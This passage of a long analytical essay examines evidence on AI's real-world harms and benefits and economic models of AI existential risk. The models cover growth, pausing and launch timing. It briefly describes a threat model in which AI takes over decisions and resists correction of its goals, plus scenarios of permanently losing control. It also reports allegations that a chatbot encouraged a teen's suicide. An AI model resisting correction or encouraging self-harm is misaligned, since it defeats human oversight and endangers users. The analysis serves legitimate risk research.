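These are the company's own figures, and they depend on its estimate of what human drivers would have done. Waymo has to report even minor crashes to the federal government, while people often don't report theirs to anyone. The company therefore compares only the more serious kinds, and raises the human figure for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that it assumes police never hear about. It also leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. *Comparison of Waymo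 Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper, used this method. The correction for unreported crashes increases Waymo's estimated reduction in injury crashes only modestly, from about 74% to 82%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurance companies fund, paid for a separate study. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The study is a preprint, and Waymo supplied the mileage and crash descriptions for its own cars,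 so the study isn't fully independent of the company.

The two studies differ most in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27, partly because their area includes Oakland and other nearby places. Waymo's own latest rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is below both benchmarks and 47% below the lower one. The comparison with the lower benchmark puts Waymo at a disadvantage, because only Waymo's figure is adjusted for minor injuries that police never record. In Austin, Waymo did no better than human drivers, but that result was based on two crashes.

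### Reasons for caution about the crash figures

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collects objections from researchers who don't work for Waymo. One is that Waymo's cars have mostly driven on slow city streets. Both studies exclude freeways from the human figures, but that doesn't fully solve the problem, because nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Nobody has the mileage data to correct for this difference.

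Injuries fell partly because Waymo's cars are often empty, so fewer people are there to get hurt. But that doesn't explain why crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82%, or why the cars injured so few pedestrians. The cars are also newer than average, but an insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo found 90% fewer injury claims even compared with recent models.

Good results on city streets don't show that the cars are ready for other roads. On 11 November 2026, California banned Waymo from its freeways after three of its cars entered a closed construction zone, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Nobody was hurt, but Waymo had tried to fix the same problem in the spring. Federal investigators are also examining whether a 2025 software update kept the cars from passing stopped school buses, because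 most of the known incidents came after it (Engadget, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). A bad update could affect the whole fleet at once, while a bad human driver endangers only the people around one car, so a good average up to June doesn't rule out a disastrous week later in the year.

### Why nobody can measure the deaths yet

When Zipper wrote in January, Waymo had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though it wasn't directly responsible for either. That is one fatal crash per 64 million miles, compared with about one death per 80 million miles for American drivers overall. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, noted that Waymo's death rate was higher than the average driver's but agreed that the cars hadn't driven far enough for a clear conclusion.

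He was right to be cautious, because the data are hardly enough to show whether Waymo's cars are as deadly as the American average or half as deadly. At the average American rate, 127 million miles would result in 1.6 deaths on average, and two or more would occur about 47% of the time. At half that rate, two or more would still occur about 19% of the time.

The comparison is also unfair to Waymo. Suppose two cars have each driven 80 million miles when they collide and one person dies. The national rate would be one death per 160 million miles, but a company that owned only one of the cars would have a rate of one per 80 million, even though its car was no more dangerous than the other. Some deaths are also hard to count. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car struck him and, police say, knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing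 him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

The engineer Phil Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles. At the average death rate, 25 people would die over that distance, which is enough to notice if the true number were half as large. Waymo agrees that it can't yet draw conclusions about deaths alone.

Whatever the true rate, the number of lives Waymo's cars have saved so far must be small. Average drivers would be expected to cause about three deaths over the 271.3 million miles the cars have driven, so the cars can hardly have prevented more than that. Over 40,000 people die on US roads each year. Automatic emergency braking roughly halves the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, and it has probably prevented more harm than Waymo because far more cars have it.

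Driverless taxis could also lead people to travel more. If their risk of an injury crash per mile is 18% of a human driver's, they reduce injuries overall as long as more than 18% of their miles replace human driving. Waymo's taxis in California carry no passengers for about half of their miles. If every passenger mile replaced a mile that somebody would have driven, about half of the taxis' miles would replace human driving, well above 18%. The share could fall below 18% if most customers would otherwise have walked or taken the train.

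### Breast screening and other medical tools

In medicine, researchers can randomly assign patients to care with or without AI, so they don't need to reconstruct a benchmark afterwards. In the Swedish MASAI trial, Kristina Lång of Lund University and her colleagues divided about 106,000 women into two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the riskiest mammograms, and one read the rest. The researchers followed the women for two years to identify interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings. They published the results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

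| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse, and the results showed this. Radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do, which matters in countries with too few radiologists.

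It's harder to say whether the extra detection will save lives. Doctors found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group but only 11 fewer afterwards, so there were 65 more in total. Some of these may be dangerous tumours that AI helped find years early. Others might never have made the woman ill, so she didn't need treatment. If most were early finds, fewer cancers should turn up in the AI group at later screenings. Measuring the effect on deaths from breast cancer would take many more years.

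Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues did count deaths in a smaller trial in Taiwan, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024. Software read the heart tracings of 15,965 hospital patients and, in the alert group, could warn a doctor that a patient had a high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. This is some of the best evidence that AI already prevents deaths, but the confidence interval only just excluded no effect. The trial also covered only one hospital system, so other hospitals need to repeat it.

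Other tools have done badly outside the company that built them. Hundreds of American hospitals used software from Epic Systems to predict sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it in 2021 on more than 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and staff still had to deal with alerts on 18% of all stays.

Using AI may also make doctors worse at working without it. At four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after. The 2025 study wasn't randomised, so something else may have caused the drop. If the loss of skill is real, a trial that only measures doctors while they have the software will overstate its benefit.

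### Weather and flood warnings

Conventional weather models solve equations for how air, heat and moisture move. AI models learn from decades of past weather and produce in minutes a forecast that used to take hours on a supercomputer. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its GenCast model beat the leading conventional system, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of weather variable and lead time. The European centre has run its own AI model alongside its conventional one since February 2025.

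Average accuracy may be the wrong measure of how well weather forecasts save lives, because unusual weather causes many of the deaths. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that the conventional European weather model still forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than leading AI models did. The AI models tended to underestimate these extremes, perhaps because their training data contained nothing like them.

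AI flood forecasting helps most where rivers have no gauges, which is common in poor countries. Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* in 2024 that their model could predict extreme floods five days ahead about as reliably as the leading global system could estimate them on the day itself.

None of these studies counted lives saved, because a forecast saves someone only if a warning reaches them and they can act on it. Before the floods of July 2021, the European flood warning system had alerted the German authorities days in advance, yet more than 180 people died in Germany. If a model predicts 60% of floods, warnings reach half of the people in danger, and 40% of those warned leave in time, then 12% of the people in danger escape because of the system. A better model that predicts 80% of floods would raise this to 16%, while getting the old model's warnings to 90% of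 people would raise it to about 22%. Where warnings already reach nearly everyone, improving the model would help more than extending their reach.

### Deaths and injuries that people attribute to AI

The evidence for everyday harm is mostly individual cases, without a comparison group. The most disturbing involve chatbots. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025, are suing OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies causing it. Other families have brought similar cases against OpenAI and Character.AI. Saved conversations are unusually good evidence of what a chatbot told someone, but they can't show what that person would have done without it.

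The number of known cases also can't show whether chatbots raise the suicide rate. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At the worldwide suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect. If ChatGPT changed that number by 1% in either direction, it would cause or prevent 720 deaths a year. A list of cases wouldn't reveal either effect, though families can sue over deaths a chatbot may have caused, while deaths it may have prevented go unreported. This doesn't excuse a product that encourages a suicidal teenager, but it means the net effect is unknown.

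Driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person is supposed to watch the road, produce better records but still lack a good benchmark. In October 2026 a Tesla killed a 71-year-old man crossing a California freeway at about 2:35 a.m. The driver told police that the self-driving mode was on, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (2026). A preliminary review of the video showed that the car braked and swerved, so it isn't clear that an attentive human would have avoided him. A pattern across many crashes is stronger evidence. In 2024 US regulators linked Tesla's older Autopilot system to at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. To tell whether such systems kill more people than they save, researchers would also need to know how many miles people drive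 with them on, and on which roads.

AI-aided fraud mostly costs people money. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of his colleagues. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI that year, but that total doesn't show how much of the loss involved AI, or how many victims would have fallen for an ordinary phone call.

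### From common accidents to rare catastrophes

The tools with the best evidence each do one job, so researchers could compare them with people doing that job without AI. A chatbot has no single alternative to compare it with, since it may replace a search engine for one user and a friend or therapist for another. Good results for narrow tools are therefore weak evidence about general models. For the reason Ord gave, they are even weaker evidence about catastrophes, which are too rare to count.

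## Would faster technological progress lower total risk?

Researchers use mathematical models to study how the pace of technological progress affects existential risk. Suppose the only aim is to minimise that risk, regardless of the income or lives lost along the way. In some models, faster progress is then safer even if new technology is dangerous, because a slower society spends more years exposed to the dangers it already has.

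### Less time in danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a world where the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, *A*. They write δ(*A*) for the yearly hazard at each level. The faster *A* grows, the less time society spends at any one level, so the total danger is:

cumulative risk = ∫ δ(*A*) ÷ (speed at which *A* grows) d*A*

The chance of survival is e^(−cumulative risk). Suppose society faces a 1% yearly hazard for 50 years and is safe afterwards. Cumulative risk is then 0.5, so the chance of survival is 61%. If technology advances twice as fast, the danger lasts 25 years and the chance of survival rises to 78%.

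Even so, faster progress can look like a mistake for decades. Suppose 50 years at a hazard of 0.1% come before the 50 years at 1%.

| Chance of having survived | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 98% | 95% | 58% |
| Double speed | 98% | 76% | 76% |

At double speed, people reach the dangerous technologies 25 years sooner. For a little over 72 years, the faster society is therefore less likely than the slower one to have survived, but after that it is more likely.

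Stopping technological progress is the worst choice in this model if the aim is to survive forever. If technology stays at a level with a 0.1% yearly hazard, the chance of survival is about 90% over a century but falls towards zero in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. If such shocks kept recurring, a catastrophe would presumably happen eventually.

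Stopping at a risk of 0.1% a year, though, gives better odds than the 61% chance in the first example for 500 years. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that stagnation might be better if the danger ahead is far greater than today's. If the hazard ahead were 10% a year for 50 years, the chance of getting through would be under 1%, and stopping would give better odds for about 5,000 years. Going on would still be the only way to reach lasting safety, so the choice depends on how much one cares about people who might live after those 5,000 years.

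A temporary pause is also different from permanent stagnation. If governments used the time to reduce their nuclear arsenals or build vaccine factories, the hazard would fall even without technological progress. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the model, concludes that pausing "merely increases exposure time", but that is true only if nothing gets safer during the pause.

### Why richer societies might become safer

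So far, nothing in the model explains why advanced technology would ever be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's explanation is that people will spend more on safety as they get richer. Aschenbrenner writes in an essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020) that faster growth makes people richer sooner, so they value life more and shift resources to safety sooner.

In the mathematical version, a planner decides what share *x* of possible consumption people actually enjoy, and gives up the rest for safety. The yearly hazard is proportional to:

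*A*^α × *x*^β

Here α is how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β is how strongly sacrifices reduce it. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard if people consume everything they can. But if they keep consumption at its old level, *x* halves and the hazard falls by half. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, so a society can always become safer by putting all its gains into protection.

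Whether it wants to do so depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, doubling everyone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. If γ is 1.5, the value falls to about 35% of what it was. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that the best policy gives humanity some chance of surviving forever only if γ is greater than 1. At exactly 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the time elapsed. Each doubling of *t* then adds the same cumulative risk, so the total grows without limit.

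When γ is above 1, the hazard rises at first, because people are poor and accept danger in return for consumption, then falls as they become willing to pay for safety. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have found it in pollution, which can rise as a country industrialises and fall once it is rich enough to clean up. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the numbers to make the curve easy to see, so 65% isn't a forecast.

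In the simulation, technology eventually allows consumption to grow by 2% a year, but people let it grow by only 0.8% and sacrifice the rest. At those rates, the share of possible consumption that they enjoy falls by about 70% each century. Today's spending is far from that path. Ord estimated that people spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the effort, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and work on smaller disasters.

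The same economics could support giving safety more weight than faster growth. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that this follows, other things being equal, if societies should care more about safety as they get richer. Growth helps in this model because it leads to spending on safety, so a society that could be persuaded to spend the money now wouldn't have to wait until it was richer.

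### Are we living through a time of perils?

The Kuznets curve would explain the time of perils, the hypothesis that existential risk is unusually high now and will later fall to a very low level if humanity survives. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) argues that people who think the risk is high need this hypothesis more than they realise.

Suppose the risk is 20% in every century. Humanity would then survive four more centuries on average, and eliminating this century's risk would raise the average to five. If the risk were 1% per century, eliminating this century's risk would also add one century. A high risk therefore doesn't make protection now more valuable, unless the risk will soon drop. If it soon drops to almost nothing, getting through this century could give humanity millions of years.

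Thorstad doubts that faster technological progress would lower total risk. The risk per century would have to stop rising, fall almost to zero and stay there, and few quantities follow that pattern. Even if the risk fell from 20% to 1% per century, humanity would last only about 100 centuries on average.

In a discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad also criticizes Aschenbrenner's earlier draft of the growth model, saying its conclusion depends on safety research reducing risk exponentially and fast. Aschenbrenner had accepted in the draft that catastrophe might be unavoidable if growth greatly increases the danger and research quickly becomes less productive.

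Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that people have mostly asserted the time of perils with little defence. They reply that their new model withstands Thorstad's criticism because it gives an economic reason for the hazard to fall even if every new technology, on its own, makes the world more dangerous. This is better than assuming that the future will be safe, but it depends on β being larger than α. They acknowledge that otherwise catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero. Nobody has measured whether protection will keep getting cheaper relative to danger, as the model requires, so someone who shares Thorstad's doubts could doubt that assumption.

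Other critics of Thorstad look for a single change that would end the danger. One such critique, *Space settlement and the time of perils*, suggests that humanity needs "a real game-changer". *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests that a benign superintelligence with no rivals, or space settlement, might permanently neutralise the other risks. Either would explain why the risk fell and stayed low, but the first requires people to survive building the superintelligence.

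Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that faster progress wouldn't raise total risk even if there is no time of perils. If the hazard never falls far enough, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed, so faster progress can't make it more likely, though it can make it happen sooner. A society lasts 1,000 years on average if its annual hazard stays at 0.1%, but only 100 years if it stays at 1%. Anyone who values those extra centuries has a reason to move slowly towards the more dangerous state.

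### When faster progress is more dangerous

The case for speed depends on everything that affects the hazard speeding up together, but some protections don't arrive sooner when technology advances faster. Negotiating a treaty and training its inspectors may take decades, however fast laboratories work. Suppose a weapon carries a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe until inspections begin in 2060 and end the danger. If scientists invent the weapon in 2050, the chance of catastrophe is about 10%. If faster progress brings the invention forward to 2040, the chance is about 18%.

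Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider an extreme case in which safety measures divide the hazard by the square of the time elapsed, regardless of the pace of technology. Humanity might then survive forever if technology grows only as the square root of time, but catastrophe is certain if it grows in proportion to time or faster.

Transition risk is another exception, because it comes from developing a technology rather than living with it. If society has to run ten experiments that each have a 1% chance of destroying it, the total risk is 9.6% whether they take one year or a hundred. Halting before the last experiment would lower that risk. Bostrom's urn of inventions fits this case if the speed at which people draw the balls doesn't change how dangerous each one is.

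Hurrying may also make each experiment riskier, for instance because researchers skip tests. Suppose that advancing through some range of technology at the current speed adds 0.20 to cumulative risk from the time it takes and 0.05 from the transitions. Doubling the speed halves the first amount and doubles the second.

| Speed | Risk from time spent | Risk from transitions | Chance of catastrophe |
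|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.40 | 0.025 | 35% |
| Current | 0.20 | 0.05 | 22% |
| Double | 0.10 | 0.10 | 18% |
| Four times | 0.05 | 0.20 | 22% |

Doubling the speed is safest here. But if the two figures for the current speed were swapped, halving the speed would be safest. The revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage 2PM quotes from the revision, this rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. A rate above zero can still be lower than today's, so this doesn't show that the world should speed up.

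Spending on safety can strengthen the case for faster progress. Without it, faster progress raises total transition risk if doubling the speed more than doubles the yearly hazard. In the 2024 model, once the planner has begun paying for safety, faster progress raises that risk only if doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by considerably more than two. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that they have probably exaggerated this effect, because they assume that a single safety effort can cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases fits that assumption, but protective equipment does not, because every laboratory needs its own.

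Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that governments choose the best policy, as judged by a planner who may care little about the distant future. They cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that actual policy falls far short of this. If it always does, growth may add danger without adding enough safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the failure would have to be severe and lasting to reverse their result, and they stress that the result is not an argument against regulating dangerous technology. Growth lowers risk in their model largely because it brings strict regulation sooner.

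These exceptions matter a great deal for AI, because much of its danger may come from building more capable systems, which is transition risk, and treaty-making and regulation won't automatically speed up when AI development does.

### How long should humanity wait to launch superintelligence?

A simpler model deals with this case directly. Suppose humanity faces a background hazard *h* each year until it launches a superintelligence. The launch carries a one-time risk *P* of existential catastrophe, but success ends all danger. While people wait, safety research shrinks *P* at a rate of *k* a year. If they launch after *t* years, the chance of survival is:

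e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *P*e^(−*kt*))

Waiting a little longer reduces the launch risk at a rate of *kP*, but exposes humanity to the background hazard, which costs *h*(1 − *P*). Waiting is worthwhile as long as the first is larger, so the best moment to launch is when *P* has fallen to:

*P* = *h*/(*k* + *h*)

Suppose the launch risk *P* is 10% now and falls at a rate *k* of 5% a year. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity should wait roughly 33 years, until *P* is about 2%. Its chance of survival is then 95%, compared with 90% if it launches now. With a background hazard of 1% a year, it should launch now, because any launch risk below 16.7% is acceptable. Launching now becomes the better choice when the background hazard exceeds about 0.56% a year.

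Most published estimates are well below that. Ord's separate figures for risks other than AI add up to about 9% per century, or 0.09% a year, which would mean waiting about 35 years in this example. At that hazard, an immediate launch would be justified only if safety research reduced *P* by less than about 0.8% of its value each year, from 10% to no lower than 9.92% in the first year.

The next table keeps *P* at 10% and *h* at 0.1%, and changes only the rate at which safety improves.

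| Yearly fall in launch risk (*k*) | Best wait | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 90.0% |
| 1% | 10 years | 90.0% |
| 5% | 33 years | 94.9% |
| 10% | 23 years | 96.7% |
| 20% | 15 years | 98.0% |

If research achieves nothing, waiting only adds danger. If it is very productive, humanity gains a lot from waiting but doesn't need to wait as long.

The assumption that success ends all danger favours an early launch. If the superintelligence removed only half of the background hazard, *h* in the rule should be that half. The best wait would then rise from 33 years to 46, or from zero to about two years if the background hazard were 1%. If the system created a lasting danger of misuse greater than the danger it removed, launching it would never reduce risk.

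A background hazard that is about to rise is a reason to launch sooner. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year for ten years, then jumps to 2% a year when a new kind of weapon becomes available. *P* would be about 6% by then, and humanity should launch just before the jump instead of waiting 33 years.

McAleese makes a similar comparison but assumes that AI risk starts at 50% and falls by a constant one percentage point a year. He uses Ord's estimates to put the state risk from sources such as nuclear war, climate change and natural hazards at 0.003% a year. A year of delay would then remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. The danger of waiting comes mainly from other new technologies such as engineered pathogens, which he puts at about 8% this century. Spread evenly, that is less than 0.1% a year, far below the one point that he thinks research removes. If all of this risk fell within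 a single decade, it would be about 0.8% a year, and waiting through that decade would gain very little.

Both of McAleese's numbers for AI are guesses, and other guesses can reverse the result. An older essay, *Differential technological development*, applied a simple model to a 2008 survey of attendees at a conference on global catastrophes and found that speeding up advanced AI could easily reduce humanity's exposure to the most extreme risks.

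A government might choose to launch an AI system even when humanity as a whole should wait. If it saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction in a nuclear war, it would accept a launch risk of up to 16.7%, even if the existential hazard to humanity were 0.1% and everyone else would be safer waiting until the launch risk fell to 2%.

### Does safety research advance during a delay?

The growth model favours speed and the waiting rule often favours delay, mainly because they differ on what improves safety. Safety improves in the growth model as technology advances and people become richer, whereas in the waiting rule it improves with each year that passes, even if nobody builds a more capable AI. The waiting rule is therefore close to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own exception for protections that depend on the passage of time.

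AI safety research probably depends on both time and technology. More time lets researchers study existing models for longer, but some faults may appear only in stronger models, which can also do more of the research themselves. Chen and colleagues' automated alignment researchers are an early sign of this. A delay could also increase risk. If chips keep getting cheaper while companies wait, more groups will be able to build a superintelligence afterwards, including some with little money for safety. McAleese calls this a hardware overhang. An overhang would reduce *k* in the waiting rule and could make it negative.

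Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats development as a gradual process instead of a single launch. Operating the current model carries state risk every month, and advancing to a stronger one carries step risk that depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. Slowing down therefore adds months of state risk and leaves step risk unchanged, unless safety research makes later models less dangerous. Gan finds that a short pause removes cumulative risk at a monthly rate of:

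*mR* − *w*

Here *m* is the rate at which research reduces all later risk, *R* is the cumulative risk still ahead, and *w* is the risk from each month of waiting. If research does not reduce later risk, *m* is zero and every month of waiting adds risk. Gan connects this comparison to earlier work by Binder and Bostrom.

Gan's numbers come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In its example, it takes 18 months to get from an AI that can automate all software engineering to one that beats top experts at nearly every mental task, and the chance of permanently losing control is 75%. At the start of that period, *m* is 0.086, *R* is 1.386 and *w* is 0.002, so pausing removes about 0.117 of cumulative risk a month. A 12-month pause then cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. But Gan chose *m* to reproduce the AI Futures Project's 40% estimate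 for a regime of strict risk limits, so the drop isn't evidence that pauses work. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same 75% and the same rate of learning, so it doesn't independently confirm the estimate either.

The scenario is more useful for seeing when a pause would help. Early on, the existing model is fairly harmless and nearly all the danger lies ahead. A 12-month pause at the start would raise the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 75.7%, even if research achieved nothing. If the company moved the computing power it had used to build stronger models into safety research, the same pause would cut the chance to 15%. After about month 16, a pause with the usual amount of safety research does more harm than good, because the current model is already very dangerous and there is little risk left for new knowledge to reduce.

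An early pause is less attractive if its lessons don't carry over to later systems. Gan also considers a case where safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the 18 months, but half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by then. The best time to begin a 12-month pause moves from the start to month nine, when the chance of catastrophe is 27%, compared with 30% for pausing immediately. If productivity rises but all the lessons carry over, pausing immediately is still best.

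Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Gan cites Amodei's argument that today's models make such research far more productive than it was a few years ago, but notes that this doesn't give a regulator a number to rely on. Companies would also learn less during a pause if they used all their computing power to serve customers instead of using it for safety research. In Gan's scenario, they would learn less than a quarter as fast.

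## How much AI risk would be worth accepting for its benefits?

People drive cars and have operations because they think the benefits are worth some danger. A society might likewise accept a higher chance of catastrophe in return for AI that made everyone much richer or let them live much longer. How much risk it should accept depends more on what people value and whose interests count than on how fast AI would make the economy grow.

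### Wealth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but might kill everyone. In his simplest model, society chooses how long to run the AI, and each year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction, a figure he admits he made up.

Running the AI for another year makes sense as long as the extra consumption is worth more than the lives at risk. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of extinction is then as bad as losing 6% of consumption. The AI adds 10% to consumption, so society should switch it on. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, and they should switch the AI off once a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

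How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), consumption has to grow 55-fold first. That takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving that long at this risk is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so society should accept a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, society should stop after only 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. But if the AI carried a 2% risk each year, that would be as bad as losing 12% of consumption, and society should never switch it on, whether γ is 1 or 2.

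Jones also considers a one-time risk when society adopts the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking under different assumptions about the benefits.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption, same mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

The acceptable risk falls so sharply because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. If γ is 2 and death counts as zero, a year of life at today's American living standards is worth 6, and even infinite consumption can't raise it above 7. Without AI, the economy would still grow by 2% a year, which would also bring people closer to that ceiling. If future well-being loses 2% of its weight each year, the whole future is worth 325 without AI and 341.7 with it. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or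 4.9%.

The value of longer lives has no such ceiling. Jones supposes that AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Future well-being then loses 1.5% of its weight each year instead of 2%, so the future is worth about a third more. That alone would justify a risk of up to 25%, since 1 − 0.015/0.02 = 0.25. In a later presentation, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) summarizes the cutoff without longer lives as "2% or less" for a γ of 2 or 3, although his own table supports that only for a γ of 3.

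The 33% result is the least convincing of these. Setting γ at 1 or below implies that society should accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption, which Jones finds unappealing. Most estimates of how people treat risk also put γ above 1. The 25% result is more plausible as a statement about values, but it assumes AI halves mortality, and AI's measured effects on deaths so far are far smaller.

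These averages also hide a conflict between rich and poor. Extra consumption is worth far more to someone in a very poor country than to a well-off American, so the poorer person has more reason to accept the risk. The cutoffs also compare using AI only with never using it, but Jones notes that it may be better to wait while the risk can still be lowered, and to apply calculations like these only once it can't.

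### Paying to lower the risk

Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He starts with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP, mostly by cutting back economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Many experts think the danger from AI is at least that large.

US government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the annual US GDP per person of $85,000. That would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year for two decades if the spending eliminated the risk. This calculation does not include benefits to future generations.

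Money might remove much less than that. In his main example, Jones assumes a 1% risk and that spending could remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter. He calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations. In 33% it was zero, because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective.

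These shares look too high given Jones's own assumptions. Spending a year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person and remove a quarter of a percentage point of risk, which is worth only $25,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to include the benefit of ten years' spending but the cost of only one. High spending is easier to justify if the risk is greater. At a 10% risk, the same $85,000 would remove 2.5 percentage points, worth $250,000. The first projects funded would also probably achieve more per dollar than later ones. The case for spending several percent of GDP therefore depends on the risk being well above 1%, or on safety research being cheaper than Jones assumes.

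In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) are more cautious about building the AI at all. They ask what a planner acting for all of humanity would choose if AI could do every economically valuable task better than people. With γ above 1, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might prefer to do without such AI unless the risk could be eliminated.

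They think the largest benefits and the danger come together. The economy might grow by 20% to 30% a year, but only if AI took over the important decisions, because people would decide too slowly to keep up. After that, people couldn't correct it. Even an AI that started with the right goals might cause harm later, for example by producing a pollutant whose effects nobody had foreseen, and then resist any change to its goals. Their formula for the chance of catastrophe has two parts:

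*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

Here *p*₁ is the chance that such AI arrives, *p*₂ that it then takes over, *p*₃ that its goals are wrong from the start, and *p*₄ that it can't be corrected if they start out right. If each is 50%, the total is about 19%, and a third of that comes from cases where the AI was aligned at first. Growiec and Prettner offer such numbers only as illustrations.

Their planner values consumption and humanity's survival, but places no separate value on longer individual lives. In Jones's model, including that benefit raised the acceptable risk from under 5% to over 25%. With γ at 2 or more, both papers imply that wealth alone justifies very little risk of extinction. They differ mainly in whether they include the possibility that AI greatly extends people's lives.

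### Bostrom's case for people now alive

Bostrom's argument centres on longer life. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone now alive will otherwise die of something. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because a roulette player could walk away and stay healthy. In his simplest model, described earlier, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any risk *x* below 97%.

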